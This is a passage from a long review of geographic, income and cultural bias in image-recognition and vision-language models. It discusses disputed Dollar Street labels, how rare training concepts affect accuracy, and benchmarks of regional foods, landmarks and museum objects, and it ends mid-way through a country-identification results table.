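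The 9% and 38.25% figures aren't quite comparable because the two studies cover different topics. Gustafson's team used only topics with an ImageNet equivalent, which leaves out many of the vaguer ones. People may also accept a loose label that GPT-4o rejects. Still, the difference is large enough that people need to check the 38.25% figure before anyone treats it as an error rate.

### Captions that name the function

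Nwatu and colleagues also tested whether better wording reduces the income gap. They had CLIP search the collection for each topic once by name and once by a description of its function. For each search, they compared the share of the relevant photographs that CLIP found in the richer half of the homes with the share it found in the poorer half.

Searching by an object's function instead of its ordinary name reduced the gap between rich and poor homes by a median of 6 percentage points, and by 11 points for SigLIP 2. The photographs, the model and the list of correct answers were the same in both searches, so the wording must have caused the change. The function captions found stoves, couches and water sources that the ordinary names had missed, including some in homes with monthly incomes below $100.

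It is less clear why the wording helped. A smaller gap can mean better results for poor homes or worse ones for rich homes, as in this invented example:

| | Found, richer homes | Found, poorer homes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic name | 70% | 40% | 30 points |
| Function, if poorer homes gain | 70% | 46% | 24 points |
| Function, if both lose | 62% | 38% | 24 points |

Searching by function narrowed the gap but found fewer correct photographs overall, so results for richer homes must have got worse. At least part of the 6-point reduction in the gap is therefore probably not an improvement for anyone.

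The team's examples show how a vague caption can make results more equal by making them less accurate. CLIP tends to respond to the nouns in a caption more than to the whole sentence. When the caption described an object that cleans dishes and utensils, CLIP returned pictures of cooking utensils. It returned cleaning equipment for a caption that described toilet paper as something people use to clean themselves.

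Captions that combined name and function, such as "A dishwasher that cleans dishes and utensils", worked better. With them, CLIP found markedly more of the right photographs in poorer homes and slightly fewer in richer ones, and its similarity scores were almost the same at every income level. This is the study's best evidence that CLIP misses some objects in poor homes because the captions are worded unsuitably. However, the evidence still depends on CLIP's own scoring of the captions, and a search doesn't show which name CLIP would give an object if it had to choose one.

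### Do people from the region accept the labels?

Gustafson and colleagues tested whether a label might make sense where the photograph was taken but seem wrong elsewhere. They showed the 2,476 disputed photographs to people in several countries and collected 12,507 judgements, about five per photograph. Annotators from the same region as the photograph rejected the label 49.1% of the time, and those from other regions 46.8% of the time. The team took these similar rates as a sign that regional differences in perception aren't a major source of variation in Dollar Street.

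That is a reasonable conclusion about regional differences, but it doesn't show that the labels are right. If a photograph of a finger is labelled "toothbrush", people in Malawi and the United States may both reject the label, and the two rejection rates would then be equal because the label is wrong for everyone. Both groups rejected nearly half of the labels, which is more important for judging whether the labels are right.

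The rates for some classes were much higher. Annotators rejected 88.4% of the disputed labels for toilet paper, 83.5% for refrigerators, 79.3% for toothbrushes and 77.8% for sofas. They suggested names such as "bucket" for toilet paper, "clay pots" for a refrigerator and "stick" for a toothbrush. Nwatu's team found much the same kinds of mismatch with language models, but here people identified them.

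The test was also not very sensitive to regional differences. It treated whole continents as regions, so someone in India could count as local for a photograph from Jordan. The study's appendix lists annotators from India, Nigeria, Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and the United States, but none from Europe. The test included only photographs whose labels annotators in Indonesia had rejected, which excluded any label that seems natural in Indonesia but strange in Nigeria.

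What people are used to may depend more on their income than on their region. An office worker in Lagos may be no more used to cleaning teeth with mud than one in Chicago. To test this, the team would have needed annotators from households like those in the photographs.

### How much of the gap each explanation could cover

The two explanations often apply to the same classes. Of the ten classes whose appearance differs most between rich and poor homes, five are also among the ten with the most disputed labels: nappies, radios, sofas, kitchen sinks and toilet paper. Sofas, kitchen sinks and toilet paper are also among the ten classes with the largest income gaps in CLIP's accuracy, as are showers, whose labels are also much disputed. With about a hundred classes in all, we would expect any two of these lists to share only one class by chance.

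Appearance must cause some of the errors, because gaps also occur where the labels are good. Annotators seldom disputed the label "ceilings", yet ceilings in rich and poor homes look very different. GeoDE provides stronger evidence, because staff checked every photograph and few of its stoves are likely to be mislabelled. CLIP still did much worse on stoves from East Asia than on those from the Americas.

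By the calculation above, texture accounts for about 1 point of the 25.7-point gap on Dollar Street, and no more than about 8. Differences in shape, light and setting could add much more, but there is no estimate of the effect of all 16 factors together.

The possible contribution of labels has an even wider range. The Atlas's 6-point gap is in search results, so it can't be subtracted from a gap in accuracy. The effect on the accuracy gap depends on how unsuitable labels are spread across incomes. Suppose 30% of low-income photographs and 10% of high-income ones had unsuitable labels, and CLIP failed on half of these because of the label. Labels would then cause 15 points of error in low-income photographs and 5 in high-income ones, which adds 10 points to the gap. If unsuitable labels were equally common at all incomes, they would add almost nothing to it.

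In an experiment that bears on both explanations, Richards and colleagues retrained only the last layer of an image classifier on Dollar Street photographs and labels. This layer turns the network's internal description of a picture into a name. The gap between regions on Dollar Street fell from 17.1 to 5.5 points. The rest of the network must already have contained much of the information needed to tell the objects apart, even in African homes.

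The retraining could have taught the model that clay stoves are stoves, or that a clay pot is labelled a refrigerator in Dollar Street. Learning odd labels can't explain all of the improvement, because the gap also fell on GeoDE, which doesn't use those labels, from 4.9 to 1.6 points. But the larger improvement on Dollar Street could come from learning either.

The mix of objects photographed could also affect Dollar Street's income gap, even if every label were right and every object looked the same everywhere. *GeoNet* (2023) proposes this mix as one of three main reasons why pictures differ between places, along with the setting and the design of the objects. If fewer of the photographs from poor homes show classes that are easy to recognise, average accuracy for those homes will be lower. Comparing the income groups class by class, and giving each class equal weight, would remove this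 effect.

Existing data could resolve much of the uncertainty about labels. Gustafson's team published its annotations, which record each photograph's income group, its factors and whether the annotator accepted the label. Researchers could recalculate CLIP's income gap without the disputed photographs, or count an answer as correct if it matches the name the annotators suggested. Labels would be a minor cause if the gap stayed close to 25.7 points, but if it fell to 15, they would account for as much as 10 points of the gap that earlier studies have treated as a failure to recognise objects.

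## Rare objects and how often they appear in training data

Stoves and toothbrushes appear in huge numbers of web pictures, even if few of them come from poor homes. Other objects hardly appear at all, or appear beside captions that don't name them. To find out how much this affects recognition, researchers compare how often an object occurs in the training data with a model's accuracy on that object.

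### How a common object becomes a rare one

Suppose a dataset contains pictures of 100 kinds of object. The most common kind appears in 100,000 pictures, the second in half that number, the third in a third of it, and so on down to the hundredth, which appears in 1,000. The ten most common kinds then account for 56% of all appearances, and the fifty rarest for 13%. On a graph that ranks the objects by frequency, the rare ones form a long, low tail, so researchers call this a long-tailed distribution.

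An object that most homes in one country own can still be rare in a global dataset. Suppose 0.2% of the pictures in a dataset of 400 million come from a country where people cook on clay stoves, and one in 2,000 of those pictures shows such a stove. The dataset has 400 pictures of clay stoves. If one in 2,000 of the other pictures shows an enamel cooker, it has nearly 200,000 pictures of enamel cookers, although people everywhere photograph their stoves equally often. An English-only filter would leave 100 pictures of clay stoves if three-quarters of the country's captions were in another language.

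### Counting names in captions

Captions can name the same object in different ways, so a search for one name can miss many pictures of it. For *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models*, Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT for other common names for each class in nine standard tests. They then searched LAION's captions for all of these names, so the count for "sneaker" included captions with "running shoes".

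Some of the matching captions were about something else, such as a tiger shark or Tiger Woods instead of a tiger. The team used Llama-2, an open language model, to compare each caption with a definition of the class and discard the false matches. They adjusted the definitions on a small sample until more than 85% of the remaining matches were correct. They could not measure how many true matches the method missed.

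A small CLIP-type model trained on LAION-400M averaged 52.5% accuracy on the rarest fifth of the classes and 65.7% on the rest. The same design trained on more than two billion image-caption pairs reached 58.4% and 68.6%, narrowing the gap from 13.2 to 10.2 points. The relation between frequency and accuracy did not hold in a test of textures, where labels such as "dotted" and "polka dotted" overlap.

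Sometimes an object is common in training data but the name used to test for it is rare. "ATM" occurs in LAION's captions about ten times as often as "cash machine", the name ImageNet uses. When Parashar and colleagues replaced each class name with its most common synonym, accuracy on the rarest fifth of classes rose from 52.5% to 56.9% without any change to the model. Part of the apparent effect of rarity therefore came from the names used in the tests. The choice of name could matter even more for an object such as a charpai, which captions might call a charpai, a woven bed or a bed.

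### Counting the pictures too

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, also checked the pictures. They took 4,029 concepts, mostly objects, from 27 existing tests and counted them in several datasets:

1. A program finds every caption that contains the concept's name. For a name of several words, it requires all of them, in any order.
2. RAM++, an image-tagging model, checks which concepts each picture shows, using short descriptions that GPT-4 wrote.
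3. The program counts a pair only if both the caption and the picture match.

This avoids counting a caption that names an object the picture doesn't show, but it can miss good pairs. For example, a program looking for "bank swallow" would not count a picture captioned "sand martin", which is another name for the same bird. The tagger may also overlook objects unlike those in its own training data. If it missed clay stoves, they would seem even rarer than they are.

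### What ten times more examples buys

The team found that accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the count:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b \log_{10} n$$

Here $n$ is the number of matching pairs, and $b$ is the number of percentage points that accuracy rises each time $n$ grows tenfold. The results for a small CLIP model trained on LAION-400M are an example.

| Matching pairs | Average accuracy | Gain over previous row |
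|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 46.4% | |
| 10 to 100 | 50.5% | 4.1 points |
| 100 to 1,000 | 56.0% | 5.4 points |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 65.0% | 9.0 points |

Accuracy rises by an average of 6.2 points with each tenfold increase in matching pairs. If an object with 50 matching pairs followed this pattern, 450 more would raise its accuracy by about 5 points, and another 4,500 would raise it by 9 more. Doubling the number of pairs would add just under 2 points.

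However, the table compares different concepts, not the same concept before and after adding pictures. Many of the rare concepts are bird species or aircraft models, which would be hard to tell apart even with plenty of examples. Udandarao and colleagues ruled out one other explanation, that models do better on common concepts because the training data contain near-copies of the test pictures. They removed the 50 million pictures most similar to the test pictures from a set of 200 million, and a model trained on the rest showed the same trend. But they didn't vary the number of pictures of one concept while keeping everything else the same, so the formula is better for predicting which objects a model will get wrong than for estimating how much extra pictures would help.

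The rest of the dataset also affects how well a model recognises rare objects. Models with the same type of image encoder averaged 27.5% on concepts with 100 to 1,000 matching pairs when trained on the 3 million pairs of Conceptual Captions, 45.7% when trained on Conceptual 12M, and 61.3% when trained on LAION-400M. The concepts in this range differ between datasets, and the amount of training may too, but a model can probably use what it has learned about common objects to recognise rarer ones. *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (2024) similarly found that uneven data harmed CLIP less than it harmed classifiers trained on fixed labels, and that this advantage grew with the amount of data.

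The lowest counts are hard to interpret. In the LAION-400M results, concepts with no matching pairs scored 47.4%, slightly more than those with one to ten. Either the count missed relevant pairs, or the model recognized these concepts without them. Accuracy also sometimes dipped for very common words, because many are broad ("dog") or have several meanings ("watch").

### "Let It Wag!"

Udandarao and colleagues built a test called "Let It Wag!" from the least frequent concepts in LAION-400M. It has about 130,000 web images, spread evenly over 290 classes. The team looked for images from after January 2023 to reduce overlap with training data, and checked the labels by hand. Half of the classes had fewer than 98 matching image-caption pairs in LAION-400M, but a few had thousands, which raised the mean to 1,096.

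The team tested 40 contrastive models. These three have the same large type of image encoder:

| Training data | ImageNet | "Let It Wag!" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP's original 400 million pairs | 75.5% | 45.3% | 30.2 points |
| English part of LAION-5B | 75.3% | 51.0% | 24.2 points |
| DataComp-1B | 79.2% | 63.0% | 16.2 points |

The top two models are almost equal on ImageNet but nearly 6 points apart on rare classes, so ImageNet scores alone may not show a real difference between models. The best model of the 40 scored 71.9% on "Let It Wag!" and 83.4% on ImageNet. Researchers still use "Let It Wag!", including in *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026), which evaluates a new way of selecting training data.

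### What later studies add

Later research has mostly confirmed that frequency predicts accuracy, and has extended the finding to combinations of objects. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) found that how often each of two objects appears in the training data predicts how well CLIP handles them together. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for emotions, with lower scores for those whose names are rarer in books, in both English and Chinese.

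The company an object keeps also matters. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) measured how strongly captions associate two concepts, using pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{PMI}(a,b) = \log \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

The top of the fraction is the share of captions that mention both concepts, and the bottom is the share expected by chance. Suppose one caption in 10,000 mentions a toothbrush and one in 1,000 mentions a courtyard. By chance, one in 10 million would mention both. If only one in 100 million does, the PMI is negative.

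On computer-generated pictures of paired objects, CLIP's accuracy rose with PMI, with a near-perfect correlation of 0.99 and an accuracy gap of 18%. This could help explain errors on familiar objects in unfamiliar homes, though the study didn't test real homes. Captions may mention toothbrushes millions of times but hardly ever in a courtyard, where a family without a bathroom might keep them.

Wang and colleagues studied the effect of making the whole dataset ten times larger. Each smaller dataset was a random sample of the larger one, so the larger one should have had about ten times as many different pictures of almost every object. The table shows how much the largest model's accuracy rose.

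| Test | From 1 to 10 billion pairs | From 10 to 100 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 8.0 points | 1.3 points |
| ImageNet | 4.0 points | 0.7 points |
| Dollar Street | 1.4 points | 1.2 points |
| GeoDE | 1.1 points | 0.1 points |

Most of these gains are far below the 6 points that the log-linear pattern might suggest. The two results are compatible because all of Wang's models had the same computing budget. A model given ten times as many pictures was trained on each one a tenth as often, so it got no more training on any one object. Adding variety seems to help much less when the amount of training stays the same.

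Rarity could explain the landmark result, since each landmark has its own name and many may have had only a few pictures among the first billion pairs. Recognition of household objects improved much less, which suggests that a shortage of pictures is not the main reason for errors on Dollar Street.

Developers still treat the long tail as a problem, but they handle it in different ways. One common method keeps every example of a rare concept and only some examples of common ones. According to *PolyGen* (2026), when a concept occurs more than $t$ times, each example is kept with probability $t$ divided by the concept's count. A threshold of 1,000 would keep all of 400 clay stove images but only about 1,000 of 200,000 enamel cooker images. *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025) describes a related method for a chat model's 85 million training images. The developers of Qwen3-VL, another chat model, sample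 well-known things more heavily than rare ones, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025).

Balancing can't supply pictures that the web doesn't have. The MetaCLIP dataset allowed up to 20,000 image-caption pairs per search term, but Parashar and colleagues found that more than half of the terms had fewer than 50. Using a different dataset may not help much either, because datasets are largely short of the same concepts. Udandarao and colleagues found correlations of 0.63 to 0.97 between the concept counts in different datasets.

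### LVIS and its rare categories

LVIS tests object detection, in which a model must find, outline and name each object in a picture. Gupta, Dollár and Girshick (2019), in *LVIS*, divided its categories by the number of training images that contain them. According to *MosaicFusion* (2023), version 1.0 has 1,203 categories:

| Group | Training images | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | 1 to 10 | 337 |
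| Common | 11 to 100 | 461 |
| Frequent | more than 100 | 405 |

"Rare" here means rare in the LVIS dataset, not on the web. In 2019 a standard detector scored 3.4 out of 100 on rare categories and 27.9 on frequent ones. Training it more often on images of rare categories raised its score on them to 13.4 and barely changed its score on frequent ones. Some of the original gap therefore came from how often the detector trained on the images, not just from how few there were.

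To choose the categories, Gupta and colleagues began with about 8,800 noun meanings from WordNet, an English dictionary database. Annotators looked for these objects in 10,000 COCO pictures, and the team dropped any they didn't find. After another round and some manual editing, 1,723 possible categories remained. An object could be included only if it had a suitable English noun and appeared in COCO, which under-represents Africa and much of Asia.

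Before the first release, the team also reviewed the categories for visual consistency and removed about 18% of them. This makes sense for a detection test, but it could exclude the categories most useful for studying geographic differences. For example, if stoves were removed because they look too different from country to country, the test couldn't show whether a model recognises them all.

### A hundred household objects

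Nwatu and colleagues searched the class lists of seven datasets for the 100 least frequent objects they had identified in Dollar Street photographs. They did this for the *Culture Affordance Atlas*, which groups objects by what people use them for.

| Dataset | Classes | Of the 100 objects, found |
|---|---|---|
| Open Images | 19,868 | 61 |
| LVIS | 1,230 | 28 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 8 |
| Dollar Street | 291 | 5 |
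| COCO | 80 | 2 |
| YFCC100M Entity (Artifacts) | 325 | 1 |
| GeoDE | 40 | 0 |

Thirty-four of the objects, including the charpai, the clay stove, the bindi and tooth powder, were on none of the lists. The size of a list explains much of the result, since a list of 40 names can't cover many unusual objects.

A dataset may contain pictures of an object without having a label for it. All 100 objects come from Dollar Street photographs, yet Dollar Street's topic list contains only five of them. GeoDE has a "stove" class that could include clay stoves, but the program matched labels by spelling rather than meaning. Nwatu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest alternatives for some of the names, such as "perfume" for "fragrance".

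The list is also an imperfect measure of cultural neglect. The 34 missing objects include laundry pods, LED lights, skylights and shaving foam, which aren't typical of poor homes. Some of the 100 are ordinary things used in unusual ways, such as a kettle for washing hands or a river for bathing. The check shows that these class lists leave out many household objects, but not how much of the omission is due to geography.

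### Does rarity measure geographic bias?

Many of the classes in "Let It Wag!" are species or aircraft. Several of its birds, including the Kentucky warbler, Cassin's finch and the western scrub jay, live in North America, the continent that supplies the most English-captioned pictures. The test also includes the ladle, which is common in kitchens but perhaps rare in captions, because people who photograph a kitchen seldom mention it. None of these classes is rare in the training data because it comes from an under-represented country.

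DataComp-1B keeps only English captions, but of the three models in the table, the one trained on it has the smallest gap between its scores on ImageNet and "Let It Wag!". This may be partly because DataComp-1B favours pictures that resemble ImageNet's, and "Let It Wag!" includes some ImageNet classes, such as the Scottish terrier. Whatever the reason, a model can do well on rare classes after training on data that exclude most of the world's languages.

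"Let It Wag!" contains pictures from Flickr and two search engines but doesn't record where they were taken, so researchers can't use it to compare regions. Tests of regional knowledge allow that comparison but don't include counts of how often the tested objects appear in training data. *CultureVLM* (2025) covers 188 countries and regions, and *BLEnD-Vis* (2025) links lower scores in some regions to a lack of training data, but scores by country can't establish that link without such counts.

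To test both rarity and geography, researchers would need to use household surveys instead of captions to choose objects that are common in people's homes or markets. They would then count how often each object appears in a public training set under all its names, including those in local languages and scripts, and check a sample of the pictures by eye. The test photographs would need to come from many homes, with each home's country and income recorded, and people who use the objects should confirm the labels.

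The test would also need equally rare objects from well-represented countries for comparison. Suppose charpais and letter openers each appear in 400 training pairs, and a model recognises 40% of the charpais but 60% of the letter openers. The number of pairs can't explain that difference. Letter openers may just be easier to recognise, so one comparison would prove little. A similar gap across dozens of such comparisons would suggest that geography matters beyond its effect on rarity, perhaps through unfamiliar settings or poor captions. If the gap disappeared, rarity would be the better explanation.

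The Atlas names 288 household objects, Dollar Street has photographs of them, and anyone can search LAION's captions. Counting how often those names appear in the captions would be an easy first step, and would show whether the charpai is rare in the training data or only missing from the lists of classes.

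## Regional foods, tools and landmarks: tests of chat models

Objects such as the charpai belong to a particular part of the world, and researchers have built tests around them, mostly for chat models.

An error in such a test can be hard to interpret. A model that describes a photograph of kaya toast, a breakfast of toasted bread and coconut jam, as "toasted bread with a sweet filling" has interpreted the image correctly but hasn't learned the dish's name. Pranav, Pandey and colleagues (2025) noticed in *Rice-VL* that models tended to treat kaya toast as ordinary Western bread. Whether a test detects this gap depends on the task.

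| Task | Example | What the model needs |
|---|---|---|
| Naming | "What is this dish?" | to connect the appearance with the name |
| Choosing | "Is this kaya toast, laksa, satay or chilli crab?" | to rule out the other three |
| Locating | "Draw a box around the kaya toast." | to tell which thing on the table the name refers to |
| Answering a question | "What do people usually drink with this?" | to know a fact about the dish, or guess well |

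A model that recognises only toast would fail the naming task. It would pass the choosing task, because none of the other dishes is bread. It would probably also pass the locating task, because the dish's name contains "toast". It might even guess "coffee" for the last task.

### Finding a named object

Bhatia, Ravi and colleagues (2024), in *From Local Concepts to Universals*, tested five models on the locating task with 591 photographs from 15 countries. They took about 50 keywords per country from a database of cultural knowledge. People who had lived in the country for at least five of the past 15 years then found a picture for each keyword and drew a box around the object. The team kept only pictures that showed at least three objects and in which the box covered less than 30% of the area, so a model couldn't succeed by boxing the whole picture.

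The score compares the model's box with the person's:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area inside both boxes}}{\text{area inside at least one box}}$$

An answer counted as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) was above 0.5. A box of the right size placed a third of its width too far to the left has an IoU of exactly 0.5, so it just fails.

Average accuracy was 64.6% for North America, 47.0% for Latin America and 44.5% for Europe. The four general-purpose models found only 19% to 28% of the South-East Asian objects. Models often drew a box around a person when asked for a bayong, a kind of bag from the Philippines. Some drew a box around an arm when asked for an ogene, a Nigerian double bell.

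"North America" here means Canada, which had only 26 photographs, the fewest of any country. With that few, a score of 65% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 18 points, and averaging over the five models barely reduces it because they were all tested on the same photographs. Canada's lead over South-East Asia is too large to be due to chance, but chance might explain its lead over Latin America. The Canadian objects were among the smallest in the test, so object size doesn't explain the lead. All five models are now old, so the study's design is more useful than its scores.

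### Boxes and questions can rank countries differently

Pranav's team used both boxes and questions in 11 South-East Asian countries. They collected about 7,000 images from the web, covering 14 subjects such as food, clothing, transport and marriage customs, and wrote more than 28,000 questions in English. Another 990 images had boxes. For the questions, a language model gave each answer three marks, which the team combined as follows:

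$$\text{score} = \frac{T + C + N/2}{3}$$

$T$ is 1 if the answer fits the question, and $C$ is 1 if it shows relevant cultural knowledge. $N$ is 2 if the answer names the right country, 1 if it names another country in the region, and 0 otherwise. An answer that is right about the dish but mentions no country scores 0.67.

The last three columns of the table are averages over six models. The six models that drew boxes were mostly different from the six that answered questions.

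| Country | Claude 3 Opus, questions | GPT-4o, questions | Average, questions | Average, questions with regional hint | Average IoU, boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.47 |
| Thailand | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| Indonesia | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.48 |
| Singapore | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Cambodia | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.26 |
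| Philippines | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| Vietnam | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| Myanmar | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Brunei | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Laos | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Timor-Leste | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.39 |

Without the hint, every model had its lowest question score for Timor-Leste. Laos came second to last on questions but close to the top on boxes. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, which did both tasks, scored 0.62 on questions about Indonesia and 0.38 on questions about Laos, but its boxes were about equally good for the two countries (0.49 and 0.51). This fits the kaya toast example, in which a model can pick out an object when given its name but knows little about it. The evidence is limited because each country had only about 90 pictures with boxes, and a box is easy to draw if the picture contains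 only one costume or one boat.

Adding the hint "This is a Southeast Asian setting" to the prompt raised the average score for all 11 countries, but some of the gain may have come from models naming a country more often. An answer worth 0.67 rises to 0.83 if the model adds the name of any country in the region, even the wrong one. With the hint, GPT-4o's score for Timor-Leste rose from 0.26 to 0.71. Naming a country can't account for all of that increase, so some of its answers must also have improved in other ways. But its score for Thailand fell from 0.72 to 0.49.

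The marking is another weakness. The team used the small Qwen model as the judge, although it was also one of the models being tested. It received the country and the name of the custom or dish, but its instructions for open questions included no reference answer. It scored 0.20 on questions about Timor-Leste, so its judgments of other models' answers about the country are doubtful.

### What models can answer without the picture

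Models can answer some questions about a picture from the question's wording alone. Faraz, Akash and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters in *IndicVisionBench*, a test of Indian culture. They gathered 4,117 photographs of subjects such as food, festivals and buildings, 615 taken by volunteers and the rest from Google Search. People wrote keywords for each picture, Google's Gemini models turned these into captions and six questions, and reviewers corrected the results.

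One of the six questions contained a false assumption, which the model had to reject. For example, it might ask which Mughal emperor built the temple in an image, when none did. The table gives English results for five of the eight models, with short-answer and false-premise questions scored out of 10.

| Model | Multiple choice | True or false | Short answer | False premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
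| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 95% | 8.5 | 5.79 |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 91% | 8.1 | 2.95 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 87% | 92% | 7.9 | 2.62 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 87% | 88% | 7.6 | 1.50 |
| Chitrarth-1 | 81% | 68% | 6.3 | 0.03 |

A multiple-choice test alone would suggest that these models know Indian culture well. Their low marks on questions with false premises show that a user who starts with a wrong idea about an object can't count on being corrected. These marks don't prove that the models lack knowledge of Indian culture, because a model may recognise the temple and still go along with the question.

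For 106 of the pictures, the team also asked the questions without showing the image. These are the short-answer marks in English:

| Model | With picture | Without picture | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.22 | 4.14 | 4.08 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 6.98 | 3.25 | 3.73 |
| Chitrarth-1 | 5.95 | 4.18 | 1.77 |

Gemini scored half as many marks without the images as with them. A question may give away the subject, and the judge, GPT-4o, could give partial marks for a plausible guess, so a mark of 4 on this test is no evidence that a model recognised the object. Gemini and Chitrarth-1, a small model built for Indian languages, did equally well without images, so the gap between their scores with images comes from how well they use the images.

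The top places in the ranking are less certain. Gemini 2.5 Flash helped write the questions and came first on all six question types. Reviewers edited the questions, but the wording may still have suited Gemini. GPT-4o judged the open answers and usually came second.

Results for India as a whole can hide differences between its regions. Faraz and colleagues recorded the state each regional picture came from and found that Gemini did consistently worse on pictures from Odisha, in the east, whatever the language of the question. They otherwise found no clear link between a picture's region and the language in which models answered best.

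### How the wrong options change the score

The difficulty of a multiple-choice question depends on its wrong answers. De Leon, Ouchi and Sakti (2026) tested this in *Tanawpamana* with 499 sites from the official register of Philippine heritage. They used one photograph per site, cropped to remove any added labels. Models had to match photographs with names, with four options per question. In the easy version, the options came from different categories, such as a church, a bridge, a fort and a house. In the hard version, all four came from the same category, so a model shown a church had to choose among four churches.

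The seven models scored between 90.0% and 99.2% on the easy version. On the hard version, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 92.9%, but the next best model scored 69.4% and the weakest 58.5%. The six models other than Gemini each lost more than 25 points, even though the two versions used nearly all the same sites and photographs.

Suppose a model can always tell a church from a bridge but doesn't know any individual church. It could score close to 100% on the easy version just by matching "church" in the name with a church in the picture. On the hard version it would have to guess and would score 25%. If a model knows a share $k$ of the sites and guesses the rest, its hard score will be

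$$k + \frac{1-k}{4}$$

By this formula, a score of 69.4% means that the model recognizes about 59% of the sites, and a score of 58.5% means about 45%. Both estimates are probably too high, because a model can often rule out one or two of the look-alikes. The easy score alone would suggest that the weakest model recognizes nine sites in ten.

The comparison between regions was less conclusive. Models averaged 69.1% on the hard version both for Mindanao, the large southern island, and for the rest of the country, even though Mindanao has fewer documented sites. But this version had only 52 sites from Mindanao, and the margin of error was nearly 8 points either way. Sites also needed a usable photograph online to be included, which favours those that models are most likely to have seen. De Leon and colleagues reasonably conclude that a large disadvantage for Mindanao is unlikely but a smaller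 one is still possible.

Models were worse at recognising sites with one of the four highest official designations, averaging 61.9% on these and 74.1% on the others. About half of this difference arose because the first group includes many churches, which are easy to confuse with one another. When the team gave both groups the same mix of categories, the gap fell to 5.7 points.

### Museum objects and misleading style

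Recognising an object is not always enough to tell where it was made. In *Pothen*, Jiang, Kabir and colleagues (2026) showed nine models photographs of 750 objects from the Metropolitan Museum of Art and the Getty, and asked them to give each object's title, culture, period, place of origin and maker in their own words. A language model compared the answers with the museums' records, and its decisions agreed with people's about 88% of the time.

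The models named the right culture for 44% to 65% of the objects, but got all five details right for only 2% to 8%. Some failures resemble the kaya toast example. One model called a Roman statue of a Muse "Standing Female Figure", which accurately describes the statue but doesn't identify it. Leaving out the title raises the average share of complete answers from 6.0% to 13.3%.

Style caused many of the errors about origin. GPT-4.1 mini classified a butter dish made in the United States by the Union Porcelain Works in 1885 as European, while Qwen-VL-Max classified it as Japanese and Pixtral 12B as Chinese. GPT-4.1 mini also attributed an American celery vase to a Delftware workshop in the Netherlands. American potters copied foreign styles, so a model that has learned what Dutch pottery looks like can mistake a good American imitation for Dutch work.

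Eight of the nine models gave the most complete answers for East Asia, and five gave the fewest for Europe, although we might expect models to do best on European pieces if Western objects dominate the training data. But the task may be harder for some regions than for others. Many European paintings have a specific title and a known painter, while the makers of many ceramics are unknown, and a model can get credit for answering "unknown". GPT-4.1 mini named the right maker for only 15.6% of objects whose maker is recorded. The test also included no East Asian sculptures. The differences between regions may therefore reflect the kinds of objects and records more than how familiar the models are with each region.

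### Dishes in unfamiliar settings

A model may rely on the setting to identify a food, even though people eat ramen in Paris and jollof rice in Osaka. Kim, Park and colleagues tested this in *World in a Frame* (2025) by editing photographs of 247 dishes from 30 countries. They placed each dish on a white background, then made versions with a second dish beside it, a street or landmark behind it, or both. They asked ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to name the dish and the country most closely associated with it.

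Adding other foods or backgrounds to the image lowered accuracy by 1 to 8 points for naming the dish and by 1 to 14 points for naming its country. Backgrounds lowered accuracy more than other dishes did. On average, 15% of the country answers switched to the country of the added dish or background, and another 12% switched to a different country on the same continent. For example, a model that correctly linked jollof rice with West Africa might link the same plate with Japan if a Japanese street appeared behind it.

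To check whether the edited pictures confused models simply because they looked cluttered or odd, the team tested Gemini on pictures with an apple, a car, a pair of scissors or a teddy bear added instead. These objects generally reduced accuracy no more than the cultural additions did, and often less. Models also did best when the dish and the addition came from the same country, which clutter can't explain. In 100 unedited photographs of meals, models likewise identified a dish more accurately next to food from the same country than next to food from elsewhere.

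These results make the other tests in this section harder to interpret. Web pictures of a regional dish often show it in its usual surroundings, with the usual bowl and side dishes. A high score on such pictures may partly measure how well a model recognizes those surroundings, and the score could fall when emigrants photograph the same dish in their new kitchens.

### Naming the country of a photograph

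Some studies treat a model's ability to identify where a photograph was taken as a measure of cultural knowledge. *Uncovering Cultural Representation Disparities in Vision-Language Models* (Kadiyala, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 100 photographs from each of 211 countries. The photographs came from Country211, a set of Flickr images labelled by country using their GPS data. Each model had to name the country without being given options, choose it from five random countries, or choose it from a list of neighbouring or culturally similar ones.

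| Region | Free answer | Similar options | Random options |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Asia | 49.1% | 69.0% | 85.5% |
| East Asia | 43.6% | 71.6% | 83.8% |
| North America | 41.9% | 73.7% | 80.2% |
| Western Europe | 30.9% | 57.9% | 77.5% |
| South America | 20.4% | 70.9% | 68.7% |
| Central Africa | 11.8% | 57.0% | 68.2% |
| Central America | 11.1% | 69.7% | 68.0% |
| All regions | 27.7% | 63.1% | 76.1% |

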